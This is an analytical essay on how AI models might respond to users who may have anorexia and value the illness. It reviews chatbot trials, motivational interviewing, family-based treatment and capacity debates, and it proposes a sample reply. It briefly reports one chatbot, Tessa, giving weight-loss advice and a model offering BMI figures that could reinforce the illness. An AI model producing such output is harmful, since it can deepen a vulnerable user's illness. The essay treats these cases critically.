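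Participants reported on their experiences before the session, after 72 hours, and after one and three months. Almost all of those who used the chatbot then started treatment. Their eating-disorder symptoms, depression and anxiety had improved significantly at one and three months. Sharp said the 12-month results, then unpublished, showed a similar pattern.

These results are encouraging for half an hour with a chatbot, but the institute reports no figures for a comparison group. The patients were already waiting for treatment, so many would probably have started it anyway. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some improve without any intervention. Sharp owns the chatbot and has an interest in its success.

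The account doesn't give a drop-out rate either, and drop-out could change the result considerably. Suppose 30 people use a chatbot, 20 improve and 10 get worse. If 8 of those 10 stop answering questionnaires, 91% of the remaining people will have improved, compared with 67% of all 30.

One participant, who used the pseudonym Kelly, said clinicians had dismissed her when she sought help in the past, partly because she purged without bingeing. The chatbot didn't judge her, and her clinician had the information by the time they met. Her account shows how such a tool can help, but she is one patient chosen for an article, so her experience can't be taken as typical.

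Evidence on prevention is also limited. In a randomised trial, Tessa's scripted course reduced concerns about weight and shape more than the control condition did. *Ethical Challenges* reports that young people and their parents and carers responded positively to KIT, an earlier body-image chatbot. That response is a reason to test KIT further, but it doesn't show that KIT prevents illness.

None of these programs works like a general assistant. Sharp's team made ED ESSI follow fixed rules so that it could give only the recommendations they had built in. ChatGPT and Claude write a new reply each time, and their users may ask about anything. *Ethical Challenges*, which Sharp co-wrote, warns that results from rule-based chatbots may not apply to AI chatbots, and that results from an AI chatbot may not hold after a software upgrade. Tessa gave its weight-loss advice after Cass had added AI-generated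 answers. Sharp's team has since begun testing generative AI too, and will need new evidence for that version.

ED ESSI's users also had a clinician to see next, while a general assistant usually has no clinician to hand over to. Sarah Barakat, a researcher at the InsideOut Institute who was not involved in the trial, told the institute that such chatbots can help people who feel ashamed or ambivalent, but that services need to combine them with human care. A general assistant could still refer users to a tested programme instead of improvising therapy, and a developer could measure how many of them start it.

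To find out whether the assistant's own replies help, researchers would need a suitable control group. *Ethical Challenges* suggests giving that group a chatbot that talks about something other than eating disorders, which would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having something to talk to. The study would also need to include people who hadn't asked for treatment. Everyone in the ED ESSI trial was already on a waiting list, but many users whose conversations suggest risk have never sought treatment.

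## Responding to anorexia when the person values the illness

Some people who have never sought treatment don't want it, because they value the illness. Clinicians see this most clearly in anorexia, which is often ego-syntonic, meaning that it fits the person's values. An assistant that offers such a user help with recovery is offering to take away something they want to keep. Therapists have tried strengthening the patient's motivation and, with adolescents, putting the parents in charge. An assistant can use only part of either approach, because it has a suspicion rather than a diagnosis and has no authority over anyone.

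### Letters to anorexia

In the late 1990s, Lucy Serpell, Janet Treasure and colleagues asked patients to write two letters to their anorexia, one addressing it as a friend and the other as an enemy. Three raters, one of them new to the field, sorted statements from the letters into themes and largely agreed, according to *Anorexia nervosa* (1999). Patients often named benefits such as feeling protected, in control and special. Eating Disorders Review (1999) reports that almost all of the 18 patients described the illness as a kind of guardian. In the enemy letters, patients complained of constant thoughts about food, feeling taken over, and damage to their relationships.

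The exercise asked for benefits, so we can't tell from the letters how much patients would have praised anorexia unprompted. But *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, a review by Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell (2017), describes interview studies that found similar themes. Norwegian researchers asked 18 women what their anorexia meant to them. Nine said it gave them a sense of strength and mastery, eight felt more worthy of compliments, and five liked the care it brought them. Four used it to communicate distress they couldn't put into words. Two connected starving with a wish to die, so an assistant shouldn't assume that someone who values anorexia expects to live with it. In a later Norwegian study, 27 of 36 women said such benefits weakened their wish to recover.

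Appearance matters less to people with anorexia than outsiders tend to think. In the letters, some patients described attractiveness as an overwhelming motive and others never mentioned it. Gregertsen and colleagues also describe an unpublished study in which healthy students filled in a questionnaire about the pros and cons of anorexia as if they had it. The students rated the benefits for appearance and fitness higher than patients did, and the costs lower than adult patients did. A developer who writes a simulated user with anorexia could make the same mistake, as could an assistant that responds to every such user by criticising unrealistic beauty standards.

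### Valuing, denial, ambivalence and starvation

Many people with anorexia are not content, though the term "ego-syntonic" can suggest that they are. *'Terminal anorexia'*, written from lived experience, disputes that anyone can experience such a distressing illness as harmonious. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* (Mulkerrin, Bamford and Serpell, 2016), participants said the illness expressed values such as discipline and hard work but damaged their friendships and family life, which they also valued.

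People may turn down help for several reasons, and the reason affects what might change their minds. The remarks in the table are invented.

| State | What the person might say | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing the illness | "I know it's anorexia, and I don't want to lose it." | Another way to get the safety or pride it gives her |
| Denying it | "There's nothing wrong with me." | A reason to trust the listener, or a medical check that doesn't require her to agree |
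| Ambivalence | "I want to get better, but I can't gain weight." | A chance to talk through both sides |
| Impairment by starvation | "I can't think about anything except food." | Eating enough again, with medical supervision if she is severely undernourished |

People can value anorexia without denying that they have it. Many of the people interviewed for *A desire for anorexia* acknowledged that it was an illness and still wanted to keep it. They can also be ambivalent about recovery. Gregertsen and colleagues describe a study of 14 users of pro-anorexia websites, one of whom said in a single sentence that she did and didn't want to recover.

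The effects of starvation are the hardest to recognise in a conversation. Gregertsen and colleagues describe a model of anorexia in which rigid thinking and positive beliefs about the illness help to keep it going, and starvation intensifies both. A user may therefore defend her diet more firmly as she becomes more undernourished. The four states also overlap, and an assistant that reads only text often cannot tell which one is present.

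### Why offers and warnings can fail

*Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms* reports a survey of people who had never had treatment. In 11 of 56 responses, people gave reasons that showed they valued their symptoms. One 17-year-old didn't want help because the disorder "would be taken away from me". She might see a helpline number as a threat. The other 45 responses didn't mention this reason, so the usual offer of help may still suit most people with symptoms.

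Mulkerrin and colleagues explain that someone who values discipline may treat a very low weight as proof that she has it. An assistant's warning that her BMI is dangerously low would then confirm to her that she is succeeding. The BMI calculations that Anthropic's reviewers saw in Opus 5 could therefore backfire even if the user believed every number. Gregertsen and colleagues add that lecturing patients about health risks may lead them to defend the illness.

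The evidence for this is mostly patients' accounts and clinical reasoning, not experiments that compared warnings with silence. Gregertsen and colleagues also cite research which found that smokers who weren't considering quitting took in less information about their habit, but we can only guess whether that applies to anorexia. Some evidence points the other way, since users of the pro-anorexia websites named the risk of death as a reason to recover. Serpell and Treasure's team thought that health information might help patients who were already worried, as long as it was presented without judgement.

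Two questionnaire studies leave it unclear whether a therapist should talk about the drawbacks of anorexia or its benefits. In one, patients who were seriously considering recovery named more drawbacks than those who weren't, but just as many benefits. In the other, a survey of 233 women, those with more severe symptoms saw more benefits in anorexia, but not fewer drawbacks. The first result suggests that someone can start to consider change while still valuing the illness, while the second suggests that the benefits people see in the illness keep them ill. Neither study can show what happens when someone tries to change these beliefs, because each only compared different people. Most of the 233 women also had no confirmed diagnosis.

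### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that avoids both lecturing and simply agreeing. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it for people with drug and alcohol problems. The therapist assumes that the person has some reasons of her own to change and tries to help her say them aloud. If the therapist argues for change instead, an ambivalent person tends to reply with the arguments against it. A session might go through these steps:

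1. The therapist asks an open question, such as what a typical day is like, and listens without judging.
2. The therapist restates what the person means, including what she likes about the illness: "Sticking to your rules makes the day feel safer."
3. When she hints at a cost ("I'm tired of thinking about food"), the therapist asks her to say more about it.
4. The therapist asks what else she cares about and how the illness fits with it.
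5. The therapist asks whether she would like some information, gives it briefly, and asks what she makes of it.
6. If she is ready, she chooses a small next step. If she isn't, the therapist doesn't push.

The fourth step has some support from Mulkerrin and colleagues' participants, who said that thinking about values unrelated to the illness helped them want to change. A patient who misses her friends, for example, may notice that she avoids them because they meet over food.

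Motivational treatments have had disappointing results in trials. *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders* (Fetahi, Søgaard and Sjögren, 2022) reviewed 13 randomised trials with 1,322 participants. Five trials found a significant improvement in some aspect of motivation, but all five had a high risk of bias. When the review pooled the comparable results, it found almost no difference between motivational treatment and the alternatives.

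| Outcome | Trials pooled | Difference from the comparison group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | 3 | 0.03 standard deviations | −0.25 to 0.31 |
| Eating-disorder symptoms | 8 | 0.02 standard deviations | −0.20 to 0.24 |
| BMI | 6 | −0.04 BMI points | −0.21 to 0.14 |

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations usually counts as small, so the trials don't rule out a small benefit or a small harm. None of the 13 trials had a low risk of bias.

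Many of the comparison groups received another therapy, often an equally intensive one, so the pooled results suggest that motivational treatment is no better than other treatment, not that it has no effect. *Improving motivation to change amongst individuals with eating disorders* (Denison-Day, Appleton and Newell) found that patients' motivation tended to rise whatever treatment they had. Motivational treatment did better than low-intensity care, though most of the studies had a high risk of bias. The comparison with low-intensity care may be more relevant to an assistant, since many of its users get no treatment.

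The trial closest to an assistant's situation tested RecoveryMANTRA, a six-week programme in which people with anorexia had motivational sessions by text chat alongside outpatient care. Fetahi and colleagues reported that patients who used it were more confident at the end that they could change than those who had only usual care, but the difference was no longer significant at follow-up. People guided the sessions, so the trial shows that this kind of conversation is possible by text but doesn't show that software can conduct it. No trial appears to have tested an AI assistant using motivational interviewing with people who have anorexia.

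Motivational work may do more to keep people in treatment than to make them better. *Psychotherapies for eating disorders* describes a guided self-help programme based on motivational interviewing. Among patients with anorexia, 63% of those who used it completed their routine treatment, compared with 29% of those who didn't. For bulimia the figures were 62% and 51%, which the review doesn't count as an improvement. *Interventions for improving adherence to psychological treatments for common mental disorders* reports a similar pattern for other conditions. Motivational sessions before therapy improved attendance or completion in several trials, but three found no greater improvement in anxiety.

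Many clinicians still consider motivation important because more motivated patients tend to do better. *Patient‐Related Factors Influencing Motivation to Change in Adolescents With First‐Onset Anorexia Nervosa* lists studies in which more motivated patients gained more weight or spent less time in hospital. But these patients may have been more motivated because they were less ill to begin with, so the findings don't show that raising a patient's motivation would improve her outcome.

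### Family-based treatment

In family-based treatment, parents act without waiting for the adolescent to want to recover. *A conceptual comparison of family-based treatment and enhanced cognitive behavior therapy* (Dalle Grave, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2019) explains that the therapist regards her as unable, for now, to control her eating because of the illness. In the first phase, which usually lasts three to four months, her parents take charge of her meals and see the therapist every week. Once the disordered behaviour has decreased, they gradually hand control back to her. In the last phase, when she has reached a normal weight, the family works on her growing independence.

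The therapist encourages parents to see the illness as separate from their child, so that they can act firmly against it without blaming her. The therapist also stresses the risk of death to make them more anxious. The same warning might sound like praise to the child, but her parents can act on it by making dinner and sitting with her while she eats.

Fewer than 40% of adolescents with anorexia meet a strict definition of remission at the end of family-based treatment, though about 75% improve. *Recent developments in treatments for eating disorders* summarises a trial of 121 adolescents in which more patients were in full remission 6 and 12 months after family-based treatment than after individual therapy. Broersma, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Psychological Treatment for Anorexia Nervosa in Adolescents*, support family therapy as the first choice, but they found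 only four trials that compared it with individual therapy, most of them too small. In those trials, the advantage of family therapy was limited to medical recovery, such as weight. It is much less certain that family therapy changes how adolescents think about food and their bodies.

CBT-E, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy, takes the opposite approach to motivation. The patient decides whether to start and which problems to work on, and the therapist never asks her to do something she hasn't agreed to. In the studies that Dalle Grave and colleagues describe, 60% to 65% of adolescents with anorexia completed CBT-E, and about 60% of those had a full response. That is 36% to 39% of everyone who started, close to the figure for family-based treatment. The two figures are based on different definitions and different patients, so they don't show that the treatments work equally well. But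 they suggest that adolescents can recover either when someone else takes control or when they choose treatment themselves.

Taking control can also have drawbacks. *I'm still here, but no one hears you* is a study of young women whose distress persisted after family-based treatment. *User satisfaction with family-based inpatient treatment for adolescent anorexia nervosa* surveyed families roughly five years after a hospital stay. Parents were positive about the treatment, while former patients reported only medium satisfaction.

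An assistant can't take the parents' place, because it can't cook, supervise a meal or arrange the medical checks that the treatment requires. It also shouldn't copy the technique of separating the person from the illness by telling a user that "the anorexia is talking", since it doesn't know that she has anorexia. For a minor like Robin, the research supports encouraging contact with an adult who can act.

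### Whether altered values remove capacity

Parents can often make treatment decisions for a 14-year-old. In many countries, doctors generally can't legally override an adult's decision if she has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand the relevant information, apply it to her own situation, weigh the options and communicate a choice. But *The ability to value* points out that patients with anorexia who refuse food often pass the standard assessments of capacity.

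Tan, Hope and Stewart argue that these assessments can miss the problem because anorexia may change a person's values while leaving her understanding intact. A patient might correctly explain that she could die and that eating would prevent it, yet say that being thin matters more to her than living. Her choice follows from her values, but if the illness produced those values, the choice may not be fully her own.

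*Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* draws on this argument and proposes that doctors also assess how far the illness has distorted a patient's values. Doctors could then judge that a patient who refuses life-saving treatment lacks capacity, and would no longer have to choose between respecting her wishes and saving her life. The proposal mostly shifts the dilemma to deciding which values count as distorted.

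Critics reply that unusual values don't remove capacity. *The ability to value* argues that clinicians should not decide which values are correct. A mountaineer who accepts a high risk of death to reach a summit can still have capacity, as can a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion.

The argument also risks being circular, an objection that *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports. If the only evidence that a patient's values are distorted is that she has anorexia, every refusal proves incapacity and the assessment adds nothing. To avoid this, an assessor would need evidence that doesn't depend on the diagnosis, such as signs that her values changed as she lost weight or changed back when she ate more during an earlier treatment. But someone who has been ill since she was 13 may have no adult values from before the illness to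 use as a comparison.

*The ability to value* suggests assessing whether a patient can value things, instead of judging what she values. It notes that many patients have conflicting values, such as wanting both to be thin and to stay alive. Clinicians disagree most sharply about adults who have been ill for many years. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* argues that some of these patients can refuse further treatment if they have capacity and clearly and consistently say they want to.

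### What later agreement proves

If patients later agree that they needed treatment, that might show their earlier refusal didn't reflect what they really wanted. Guarda, Pinto and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, studied 139 patients at an American hospital programme for eating disorders. On admission, 46 did not agree that they needed to be there. Two weeks later, 20 of the 46 agreed that they did. The change was much more common among adults (17 of 30) than among patients under 18 (3 of 16).

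Patients' ratings of how much pressure they had felt and how fair the process had been did not change significantly over the two weeks. A patient can evidently come to believe that she needed to be in hospital without thinking that people treated her well.

The result has several weaknesses, most of which Guarda and colleagues acknowledge. Complete data were available for only 139 of 299 admissions. The patients answered while in hospital and may have wanted to please the staff or worried that a wrong answer would delay their discharge. All the adults had entered voluntarily, though often under pressure, so the study provides no evidence about adults whom a court or doctor had committed. The researchers also counted a neutral answer as disagreement, so a patient who moved from "unsure" to "probably" would count as having changed her mind.

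An earlier study avoided one of these problems by asking patients again four to eight weeks after discharge, when they no longer had to worry about being discharged. Of those who had not believed they needed to be in hospital, 52% now believed they had needed it. However, the study covered general psychiatric patients rather than eating-disorder patients.

*Eating Disorders and Coercion*, an editorial on Guarda and colleagues' study, interprets a patient's sincere change of mind as her autonomy returning. But she may instead have adopted the view of the people she spent weeks with, who all believed she was ill. Knowing whether she still held that view years later, away from the hospital, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

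Anyone who counts patients' later agreement as evidence for pressure also has to count their later disagreement as evidence against it. After two weeks, 26 of the 46 patients still didn't agree that they needed admission. In *Which option would you take?* (1995), an anonymous patient describes a treatment she agreed to at 15 as a "destructive episode" that took her and her parents years to put behind them. If a clinician treats agreement as a sign of recovery and disagreement as a symptom, no patient's opinion could show that the pressure was wrong.

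A patient's later agreement might justify a doctor in pressing for treatment that is likely to help, but it doesn't justify the same pressure from an AI assistant, which can't offer treatment and may be wrong about the illness.

### Four ways an assistant could respond

An assistant can decline to write a diet plan without settling the dispute about capacity, because declining doesn't force the user to do anything. She can still eat as she likes and look for a plan elsewhere. But the developer has to decide what the assistant will help with and how it will talk to her. The table compares four ways to respond when someone who may have anorexia and value it asks for help losing more weight.

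| Response | Likely effect if she is ill | Cost if she is healthy | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | It helps her lose more weight | None, if the plan is safe for her | Clinical evidence that low weight is dangerous |
| Refuse and end the discussion | She may look elsewhere and disclose less next time | She loses useful help | Analogy with blocking on social media |
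| Argue that she is ill | She may defend the illness | She feels accused | Patients' accounts and clinical opinion |
| Decline to help with restriction but keep talking | She gets no plan, but can still talk about what the illness does for her | She loses one kind of help | Analogy with motivational interviewing |

The best argument for writing a restrictive eating plan for someone with anorexia is that she may otherwise find a more extreme one. Doctors sometimes accept a lesser harm for this reason, but they can weigh the patient and test her blood. An assistant can't tell whether she is following the plan or eating even less than it allows.

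Refusing outright is simple, and the user is less likely to get around it with a false explanation. But she may not talk about eating with anyone else.

The assistant may do well to state a medical danger plainly once, partly because some patients give the risk of death as a reason to recover. If the person rejects the warning, repeating it is less likely to persuade her than to start an argument she can win by holding out, even though the medical facts support the assistant.

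Declining to help with restriction while continuing to talk seems the best of the four options. Refusing has firm medical grounds when the user is already underweight. The case for continuing to talk is much weaker, because it is based on a therapy that trained people deliver to patients, and trials of that therapy have had mostly null results. Continuing to talk might also lead a user to prefer the assistant to people who could do more for her.

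### A user who wants no concern

Suppose an adult called Nora tells an assistant that she is underweight and wants to lose more weight. She says she feels better than ever, has read the research and knows the risks, and that keeping to her diet makes her feel strong. She asks for a stricter plan and doesn't want the assistant to express concern.

Nora may be as well informed as she says, but many patients with anorexia can explain the risks accurately, so her knowledge doesn't show that the plan is safe. Her statement that she is well is also weak evidence, since people with and without an eating disorder may be equally likely to say it. Her weight and her goal are much stronger evidence.

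Her request for no concern is really two requests. One is about tone, and the assistant can respect most of it. The other is that it should help her as though there were no danger, and it can decline that. It might reply:

> I believe you when you say you've read up on this, and I won't lecture you. I can't help you lose more weight because you're already underweight, and I'd tell anyone the same. It's worth having a doctor check your heart and blood, even if you feel well. I'm happy to help with other things or keep talking about this. You said that sticking to your diet makes you feel strong. What else is important to you?

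The reply gives a reason that would apply to anyone at Nora's weight, with or without anorexia, and makes no judgement about her capacity. Suggesting a medical check has a clinical basis because a person can feel well and still be in danger, and Nora can have the check without agreeing that she is ill. The reply doesn't state her BMI or describe how thin she is, because she might take either as praise.

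The last two sentences come from motivational interviewing. They acknowledge what Nora gets from the diet without approving of it, and the question gives her a chance to mention something she may be giving up for the diet. No study shows that such a question from an assistant would help her.

If Nora answers that she used to love hiking with her sister but is too tired now, the assistant can ask what she misses about it. It shouldn't tell her that the diet is to blame, because she may be about to say so herself. If she answers that nothing else matters, it can say it's sorry to hear that and ask how she has been feeling, since her answer could be a sign of depression. If she describes fainting or says she wants to die, the assistant should urge her to get emergency help, whatever she asked for earlier.

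She may also tell the assistant to drop the subject, which it can do without changing its position on the plan. If she then asks for help with a job application, it should help without bringing up her weight.
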